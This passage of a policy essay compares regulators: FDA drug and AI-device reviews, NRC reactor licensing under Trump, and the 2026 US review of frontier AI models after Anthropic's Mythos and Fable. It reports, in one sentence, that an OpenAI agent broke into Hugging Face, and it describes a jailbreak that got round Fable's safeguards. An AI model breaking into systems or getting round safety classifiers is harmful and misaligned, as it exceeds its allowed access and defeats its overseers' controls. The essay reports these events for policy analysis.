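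In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had replied to the first study, reject the link between deadlines and safety problems. They report clear errors in the data and obvious variables that the analysis left out. With cleaner data and those variables added, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. A false link could arise because a drug that is hard to judge may keep reviewers busy until the last week and also be more likely to cause safety problems later, however long they spend on it. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease and for how new the treatment was, but that may not capture everything that makes a drug hard to judge.

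Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before big national holidays, although no rule requires it. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20 percent of approvals come in December surges, when an even spread would put about 8 percent in each month. The drugs approved in these surges went on to have more adverse effects, including deaths. A drug is not harder to judge because its review ends near Christmas, so this evidence is less open to the objection that drugs approved near a deadline are the difficult ones. Regulators could still be choosing to finish the doubtful drugs before the holiday.

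The bunching of approvals is well established, and rushing probably led to worse results for some drugs, though the size of the effect is in dispute. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, whereas the patent office assigned applications to examiners more or less randomly. The 2012 study also left out drugs that FDA never approved, so it cannot show whether deadlines led to hasty refusals.

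### Whether the fees buy deference

By fiscal 2012, industry fees covered 52 percent of the FDA's human drugs programme and paid for more than 2,000 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. Relying on this money gives the agency a reason to keep the industry happy.

The 1992 law limited FDA's incentive to favor approval. A company paid for its application whatever the outcome, and FDA could meet its target by refusing a drug on time. The patent office, by contrast, earns much of its income only from the patents it grants. FDA also collected annual fees on products sold, but Congress fixed the total it could collect each year, so approving one more drug did not obviously enlarge its budget.

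The fees gave the industry a say in FDA's priorities. Before each renewal the agency worked out its targets with the companies, and until 2007 the law did not require it to involve consumers. At first FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications. From 2002 it could also spend them on monitoring the side effects of drugs already on sale, which allowed it to double the staff who did that work. Some FDA employees reported pressure to meet the deadlines.

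Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires policy to move away from the public interest. The industry meant to speed up reviews and succeeded, but many patients wanted the same thing, and Kennedy himself came to think that slow approvals were harmful. Whether the deal harmed the public depends on the disputed safety evidence and on how many people the faster approvals helped. Companies more clearly weakened FDA by hiring away its new reviewers, often for twice the pay, about two years after they joined, just as they were becoming productive.

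FDA's current fee programme runs to the end of fiscal 2027, so Congress will soon have to decide whether to renew it.

### AI-enabled medical devices

People who propose an agency like FDA for frontier AI usually have drug approval in mind, but FDA also licenses medical devices. Lists of the AI-enabled devices it has allowed onto the market go back to 1995, according to *FDA-cleared AI* from Becker's ASC. Most of these devices help doctors read medical images.

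Devices reach the market by easier routes than drugs. In 1983 the managers of FDA's device centre argued against charging fees for certain reviews because FDA did not have to act on them. If it did not respond within a set period, its silence had the same effect as approval. Manufacturers now need a decision, and FDA lists AI devices authorised through any of three routes. Premarket approval is the most demanding. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk. Nearly all AI devices have used the third, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

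Comparing a device with an earlier one saves everyone a lot of work when the two are alike, but it can also let standards slip gradually. Suppose reviewers accept a program that finds 98 percent as many tumours as the one before it. If this happens ten times in a row, the newest program will find only about 82 percent as many tumours as the original, even though each drop was small.

The number of AI medical devices has grown quickly. FDA's list contained 1,614 in September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). IntuitionLabs cites 1,451 authorised by the end of 2025. FDA cautions that its list is not comprehensive, because it identifies devices by AI terms in their public summaries.

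Few of these devices have had a proper clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of 1,357 AI devices, identified from FDA's database and a radiologists' catalogue in early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, meaning one planned in advance and then run on new patients. Three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Manufacturers often test their software on stored images, so the rest may have been tested that way. But a program that does well on stored images can still fail to help patients in a busy hospital.

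### Early recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most of them for faulty diagnoses or measurements. Of those recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But almost 97 percent of the 950 devices had no recall in their first year.

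Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that big companies sell to more hospitals, where more people are likely to spot a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study.

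These studies do not tie the recalls to a shortage of reviewers. Lee and colleagues did not examine how many staff FDA had or how long they spent on each device. A simpler explanation for the missing trials is that 510(k) clearance does not require a company to test its device prospectively on people. More staff would not give FDA a general requirement of that kind to enforce, much as the Minerals Management Service had no rule on negative-pressure tests.

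FDA cut its workforce in early 2025, including staff who reviewed devices, but there is little evidence of how this affected the reviews. The recall study's data end in November 2024, before the cuts. In *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, Lenz (2025) thought the cuts did not explain why the AI device list was out of date, because FDA had last updated it in September 2024, well before the cuts. FDA continued to clear devices, and the latest clearance on the 2026 list dates from 29 June. The number of clearances does not show whether the remaining reviewers took longer over each device or checked less, and some of the recalls that might give an answer will not happen for years.

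Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective tests or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies more evidence. If clearances lapsed, a company with no new evidence would have to stop selling a device already in use, whereas now it can keep selling by default. FDA would also have to make a second decision on every device. If it were short of reviewers when hundreds of clearances came up for renewal, it would have to choose between extending them without review and taking useful products away from hospitals.

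Generative AI will make comparisons with older devices harder. In an August discussion paper, the FDA asked how it should assess such products before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). A program that answers open-ended medical questions has no close equivalent among tools that mark a suspicious spot on a scan, so reviewers would have to judge much more of it without relying on an earlier device.

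## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: slow licensing and imposed deadlines

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress set up the agency in 1974 to regulate nuclear power but not to promote it, according to S&P Global. Five commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, run the NRC.

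Critics say the Commission has blocked the industry it regulates. According to President Donald Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978. Of the far fewer authorised since, only two had entered commercial operation by May 2025, according to the same order.

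### How a reactor gets a licence

Commission staff check a proposed reactor against the safety rules, write a safety evaluation and assess the effects on the environment. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews applications, and the Commission holds a hearing. A company can first apply for a permit to build the plant, but it then needs a separate licence to load fuel and run it, and it has to wait if the Commission does not act.

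The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviewers' time. If the rate were $300, a 40,000-hour review would cost $12 million. The FDA charges a fixed application fee, so it collects no more for a longer review. In his order, Trump accused the NRC of long reviews that "maximize fees", but he gave no evidence that anyone had prolonged a review to collect more money.

Reviews could take years. NuScale Power submitted a design for a small reactor at the end of 2016. Staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the Commission certified the design in January 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million preparing the application. Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 to build and run a small reactor in Idaho. The Commission refused in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the plant's safety systems, though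 Oklo was free to apply again.

### Caution, weak applications or a weak market

Trump's order blames excessive caution, saying the Commission tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without weighing the harm that caution could do. This is close to Carpenter's account of how the FDA protects its reputation. A regulator who approved a dangerous reactor would face an inquiry, but nobody can identify the people who breathed dirtier air because a reactor was never built. But the United States has had no serious nuclear accident since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and ProPublica reports that many experts credit strict regulation.

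The order also criticizes the Commission's model of radiation risk, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose and that no dose is safe. Under that model, even a tiny reduction in exposure does some good. A related standard requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" but gives designers no fixed level at which they can stop reducing it, and hiring more reviewers would not change that.

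In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, said that cheap natural gas and a lack of financing had held back construction. He called Trump's overhaul a test of the theory that overregulation was to blame. If he is right, faster permits will not lead to many more nuclear plants. The executive order's count of reactors can't settle whether regulation or the market was responsible, because it doesn't show how many companies applied or how many gave up for financial reasons.

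Poor applications caused some of the delay. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) recommended that the Commission develop a procedure for scheduling reviews of incomplete applications, including those for entirely new designs. The Commission replied that it would very rarely accept incomplete applications in future and would instead start parts of the review before formally accepting an application. The Commission's rules also fit some new designs badly because it wrote them for very large water-cooled reactors. ProPublica gives the example of rules on fence height, which may make little sense for a reactor buried underground.

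A shortage of staff probably contributed too, but there is little evidence of how much. In 2023 GAO found that the Commission had trouble hiring and keeping the people it needed to license advanced reactors, and did not know whether its recruitment incentives worked. GAO was mainly warning about future applications, and did not estimate how many months the shortage had already added to licensing.

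### The 2024 law and the 2025 order

Reform began before Trump returned to office. The ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in 2024, directed the Commission to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. It also gave the agency new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. GAO's September 2026 report *Nuclear Power* found that in two years the Commission had paid 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses and had not used the other two powers.

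Trump's order of 23 May 2025 went much further. It told the Commission to:

- decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on whether an existing one may keep operating;
- enforce those limits by capping the hourly fees it can collect;
- create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense departments have tested, without reopening risks those departments have already addressed;
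- reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum;
- cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors could grow;
- finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months.

If the NRC missed a deadline, it would have to keep working without payment, but the reactor would not be licensed automatically. The deadline could be paused only if the applicant was at fault, so an overworked office would have a reason to blame the applicant for any delay, much as EPA's chemicals office gets companies to agree to pauses. Reviewers might also rush to approve applications, as FDA reviewers may have done just before drug deadlines.

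In June 2025 Trump became the first president to fire an NRC commissioner when he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat. Matthew Marzano, another Democrat, later told senators it was a "possibility" that he would lose his job if he refused on safety grounds to approve a reactor the administration favoured (Portuondo and Camacho, 2025, *Dem NRC Members Warn They Could Be Fired Over Safety Decisions*).

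### The "rubber stamp" remark

Soon after the order, officials from the Energy Department and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, met the Commission's leaders to discuss reactors that other departments had tested. *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) reported that the officials expected the Commission to approve these designs as a matter of course. Two of its three anonymous sources said Adam Blake of DOGE had used the term "rubber stamp". Neither Blake nor the White House answered requests for comment.

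David Wright, who chaired the Commission at the time, confirmed the remark to a Senate committee in September 2025 but attributed it to Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer. According to Wright, Cohen said the Commission would "sort of rubber-stamp" what the two departments did. Wright said he had replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen had proposed that Commission staff join the Energy Department's reviews so both agencies could check a design at the same time.

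The accounts disagree about who spoke and what the speaker meant. But according to records ProPublica read of a separate meeting in Idaho, Cohen told Energy Department officials to assume that the Commission was "going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". That proves what Cohen expected and makes the innocent explanation harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that the Commission complied.

Guidance from January 2026 resembles the more innocent version, because it lets Commission staff observe a company's work with the other departments, ask questions and give feedback on safety. Stephen Burns, who chaired the Commission under President Obama, called it a "good thing", but said the real test would be how the Commission treated designs that those departments had already approved.

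In April the Commission proposed a rule to make it easier to license reactor designs authorised by the Departments of Energy or Defense. Its stated purpose was to give applicants "an additional means" of demonstrating safety (Nuclear News, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). Opponents called it the Rubber-Stamp Rule, and thirteen organisations argued that it would let designs bypass legally required safety reviews (Beyond Nuclear and NIRS, *13 ORGANIZATIONS*, 2026). The Commission nevertheless finalised a rule on 22 October that lets applicants use the departments' analyses and test data (Patel, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026).

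Using another agency's test results can avoid much needless repetition. It becomes deference if Commission staff do not check how the tests were done or whether they cover the commercial plant. A test reactor in a remote desert raises different questions from a power station near a town, and may run for a much shorter time. The Energy Department also wants more reactors built, which is why Congress separated promotion from regulation.

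### Three permits and 500 fewer staff

The Commission issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects in 2026. The second went to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, for a small reactor at Clinch River. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the formal review began in July 2025. Staff finished the safety evaluation in June 2026, and the Commission held a hearing in August and granted the permit in September. The process took 14 months, four fewer than planned.

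The third permit was for Long Mott, four gas-cooled reactors that would supply steam to a Dow chemical plant in Texas. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reports that the Commission met its 18-month schedule and that staff completed the safety evaluation a month early.

These times are short, but they make the Commission look a little faster than it is. Both projects still need an operating licence. The Tennessee Valley Authority had held an early permit for its site since 2019. And if staff now do some of the work before accepting an application, a count that starts at acceptance leaves out part of the review.

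The order may not fully explain the faster licensing either. An 18-month review that ended in November 2026 must have begun around May 2025, when Trump signed the order. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports nuclear power, told Camacho that the Commission had already been getting faster. Most of the new regulations were not in force. In September 2026 the agency was still finishing its proposals for them, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

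Meanwhile, GAO found that the Commission had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026, with especially heavy losses among safety teams and people with at least ten years' experience. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost many senior executives and subject experts.

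The permits suggest that a shortage of staff does not always cause delay. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that the Commission said it had finished the Long Mott review early by using a core team of experts and working closely with the applicant. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that a Commission official also credited AI tools with shortening reviews. These explanations are plausible, but both come from the agency itself.

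Alternatively, the Commission may have protected its most visible work and let the shortage affect the rest. Its lawyers withdrew from one licensing hearing because of "limited resources", which the judge said had not happened in more than 20 years. Draft rules would cut inspection time for emergency preparedness by 56 percent, according to ProPublica. Work like this attracts little publicity when it is done properly, so it is tempting to cut.

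The White House sped up decisions it wanted quickly but slowed some of the agency's other work. Since February 2025, it has reviewed the Commission's significant draft rules before the public sees them. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but the White House still had not approved it the following February.

### Whether scrutiny fell

Allison Macfarlane, another Obama-era chair, told ProPublica that the Commission was no longer independent and that its safety culture was under threat. Scott Morris, formerly its second most senior career operations official, voted for Trump twice and broadly supports deregulation, but he thinks political appointees now have a dangerous amount of influence over decisions. Other officials said that staff hesitate to raise concerns the industry or the White House might dislike.

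Supporters see an overdue correction. Brett Rampal of the consultancy Veriten said the Commission had been "frozen in time". Ho Nieh, who became chair in January 2026, presented both permits as proof that careful reviews can be quick. Greenwald also wants faster decisions, but would like the administration to restore more of the agency's independence.

Most of this argument is about who controls the Commission. None of these critics identifies a specific hazard that staff missed at Clinch River or Long Mott. Reports on the 2026 permits mention no refusals, but three approvals are too few to prove rubber-stamping, especially if the agency now turns away weak applications before formal review begins. It would help to know how many design changes reviewers demanded and how often managers overruled them. One official working on licensing told ProPublica that, at this speed, it was hard to tell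 whether the changes removed unnecessary steps or made the public less safe.

There will be no operating record to check that against for years, because neither plant is allowed to run yet. Dow has not committed to building Long Mott, which gives Lyman's explanation some early support.

Still, an agency known for caution issued permits on or ahead of schedule within 18 months of the order, even though it was losing staff and the law still required its explicit approval. This is good evidence that political pressure can change how quickly a regulator decides, but it only suggests that pressure also changes how carefully the regulator decides. The pressure may change again in January 2027, when Democrats take over the congressional committees that oversee the Commission. The unit that tests frontier AI models has less protection from such changes, because it is part of the Commerce Department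 and has no separately confirmed commissioners who could resist the White House.

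## The United States government's review of frontier AI models in 2026

The Commerce Department's AI testing unit began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but cannot license or ban them. Companies give the staff access to their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

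The default rule therefore favoured release, but in June 2026 the government reversed it for one company in an afternoon.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and instead gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so they could fix their own software before attackers found the flaws (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Until then the White House had mostly tried to keep regulators away from AI companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called Mythos the first model to cause panic.

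In late May, the White House abruptly postponed President Trump's signing of an executive order on government review of frontier AI models, to which AI executives had been invited, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft would have asked companies to let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives said this would slow them down, and the final version allowed up to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

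Trump signed on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review with these features:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
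- Developers may volunteer such models for government examination for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The order does not mention CAISI. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing budgets and left unclear who would do technical work such as developing the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposed having federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments.

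### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got round its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

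At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued instead. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

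The law firm called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for a publicly available system that people use over the internet.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people Trump listens to, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI had only a minor role. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it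 went offline, but their results appear to have had little influence.

The public evidence for the block was thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could spot the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every older model that Anthropic tried could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask. Both the test results and Moussouris's account depend on Anthropic, which ran the tests and chose to show her the report. But other security experts also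 wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

Officials may have had better reasons than the ones they gave. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Anthropic had damaged its standing with security officials by adding about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved for access to Mythos. One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter and reported that it cited possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

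There was also a reasonable technical argument for caution. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking capabilities. A small gap in those safeguards could have indicated larger ones. But nobody has published a test showing that the gap Amazon found led to anything dangerous.

The government refused within about a day of Jassy's call, while the office it had set up to assess such models took no part. The earlier cases might lead one to expect a weak regulator to approve or delay, but here a shortage of capacity allowed officials to refuse without having to base their decision on technical evidence.

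In June, CAISSI mainly lacked legal power. Nobody in the government had to ask for its findings before acting, or explain why they had departed from them, and doubling the number of testers would not have changed that. CAISSI is also short of money and staff, but Transformer says its technical talent is widely regarded as some of the best in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

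### How the models came back

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and a US official told Axios that CAISSI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. If that account is right, the experts had more say in lifting the block than in imposing it. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

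Anthropic's main change was a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask the main one to do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often when people are writing or fixing ordinary code. Anthropic also says that CAISSI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers meant that the old safeguards were already that strong, the emergency is hard to explain. But this is Anthropic's summary of its examiner's opinion, and outsiders could not check whether the researchers had reservations, because the administration had stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments that same month.

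The government said little about testing when it explained the reversal. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). In a letter that Reuters saw, he said he had lifted the controls after the company agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks (DW). Bessent and Wiles had been pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Politics may have influenced the approval as much as the refusal.

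Anthropic also promised to assign its own technical staff to work beside government evaluators and to supply computing power for their tests. A small unit could use this help, but it would then depend on the company for some of the resources it needs to oversee the company.

OpenAI had a gentler experience. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to start that way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release 12 days later, on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government did not publish what it had tested or why it was satisfied, so it is unclear how much careful testing took place in that time.

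### An unpublished framework and a "morally binding" accord

On 4 August White House officials met companies to go over the finished review process, which the officials called a voluntary framework and did not plan to publish. People at the meeting could read it but could not scan or photograph it, so participating companies have been relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

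The framework covers closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the 30-day review, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

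Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. One critic told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works. Keeping the test secret stops companies from tuning a model to pass it, whereas hiding the procedure mostly hurts companies that were not at the meeting. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) feared that this would give the invited firms a head start.

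By 9 September OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's own highest level of cybersecurity risk. Sources told Axios that companies still did not know who in the government would review their models or how to contact the reviewers. They also said the framework contained no process for publicly reporting incidents, although an OpenAI agent had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Because the framework is secret and CAISSI's findings are unpublished, outsiders depend on leaks and company statements to learn how officials handled later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

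The government then publicly put more emphasis on trusting the companies. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. At the same event, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

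The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. For now, it lets the company choose its auditor and leaves the government to take the results largely on trust. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies were keeping their promises.

### CAISSI and its British counterpart

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. In 2026 it has about $15 million, because it can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's annual allocation at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer, which counts the loan, says the British institute has almost six times as much as CAISSI. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million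 to $90 million.

The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI and well over one and a half times as much money per employee. The extra money matters because testing frontier models takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing.

Neither body has direct regulatory powers, but the British one features more prominently in the companies' own reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and neither credits CAISSI with any, according to Transformer. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies decide which findings to mention and CAISSI may have passed on some that were classified. The difference could also reflect money, skill or the access each company allowed.

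The British institute seems to have more influence inside its government than CAISI does, too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The British institute also lacks statutory power, which makes it harder to blame CAISI's position entirely on that. Access to ministers and a steady flow of useful findings may partly make up for the lack of statutory power, at least while ministers are interested.

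CAISSI has had little stability in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, a move that Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. Fall replaced him but resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In May the Commerce Department removed details of three testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISSI's model assessments from being made public, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

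Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the unit more attention and perhaps more money.

Both could happen. In June the people making the decision had little need for the unit, and direct access to the White House might fix that. But a tester who reports informally to the people she is supposed to inform has little protection when her results are unwelcome. Publishing her results regularly would give her some protection, because officials who rejected them would have to do so publicly.

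### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that three steps together created a licensing system in all but name, though none did so alone. An order promised no licensing, an export ban followed ten days later, and then a rival held back its own model at the government's request. The centre fears that a president could use this power to favour friends, and gives the hypothetical example of letting one party use a new model before an election while making the other wait. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

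Its claim that the ban frightened OpenAI is an inference, though a fair one. A person familiar with the events told Axios that companies would not dare to cross the White House. An administration official gave stronger evidence in the same article, saying that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration, which is close to a definition of licensing.

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an "FDA for AI" but considers the present arrangement worse. A formal licensing agency must work within powers granted by Congress, give public reasons tied to particular risks, and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence it had heard only by word of mouth. This argument is persuasive on the narrow question of whether anyone can trace and challenge a decision. Cato goes too far in writing that there had been no sign that export controls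 were possible. According to Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had needed a threat to cut off that access.

The administration maintains that its review is voluntary and that Anthropic brought the ban on itself. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the June order and that their "hands were tied". The administration had some grounds for saying the ban was not a general licensing rule, since it named one company and officials said no other model had reached Mythos's level. The order's disclaimer also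 covers only its own section, and Lutnick used export law instead.

The complaint about the June order is weaker. Fable came out a week after Trump signed the order, before the voluntary review it called for existed. Anthropic says it notified the government of the launch several times and received explicit approval. The officials' accounts also suggest that the company's attitude mattered a good deal. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said the ban would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously, and another said a change of attitude might be enough to settle the matter. If the government had reviewed the model against a published standard, it would have had to say which test the model failed.

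"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description for the most capable closed models between June and early July. It is less clear whether the term still fits after the September accord, because outsiders cannot see whether officials have made another company wait. On the night of the ban, Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

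### Bills to fund CAISSI or fix its role

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISSI's job into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Science Committee took up the bill in the last week of June. Some members wanted more money for the unit, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISSI out of NIST and give it more authority. Establishing the unit by statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it recruit. As Transformer describes it, the bill would not require anyone to act on the unit's findings.

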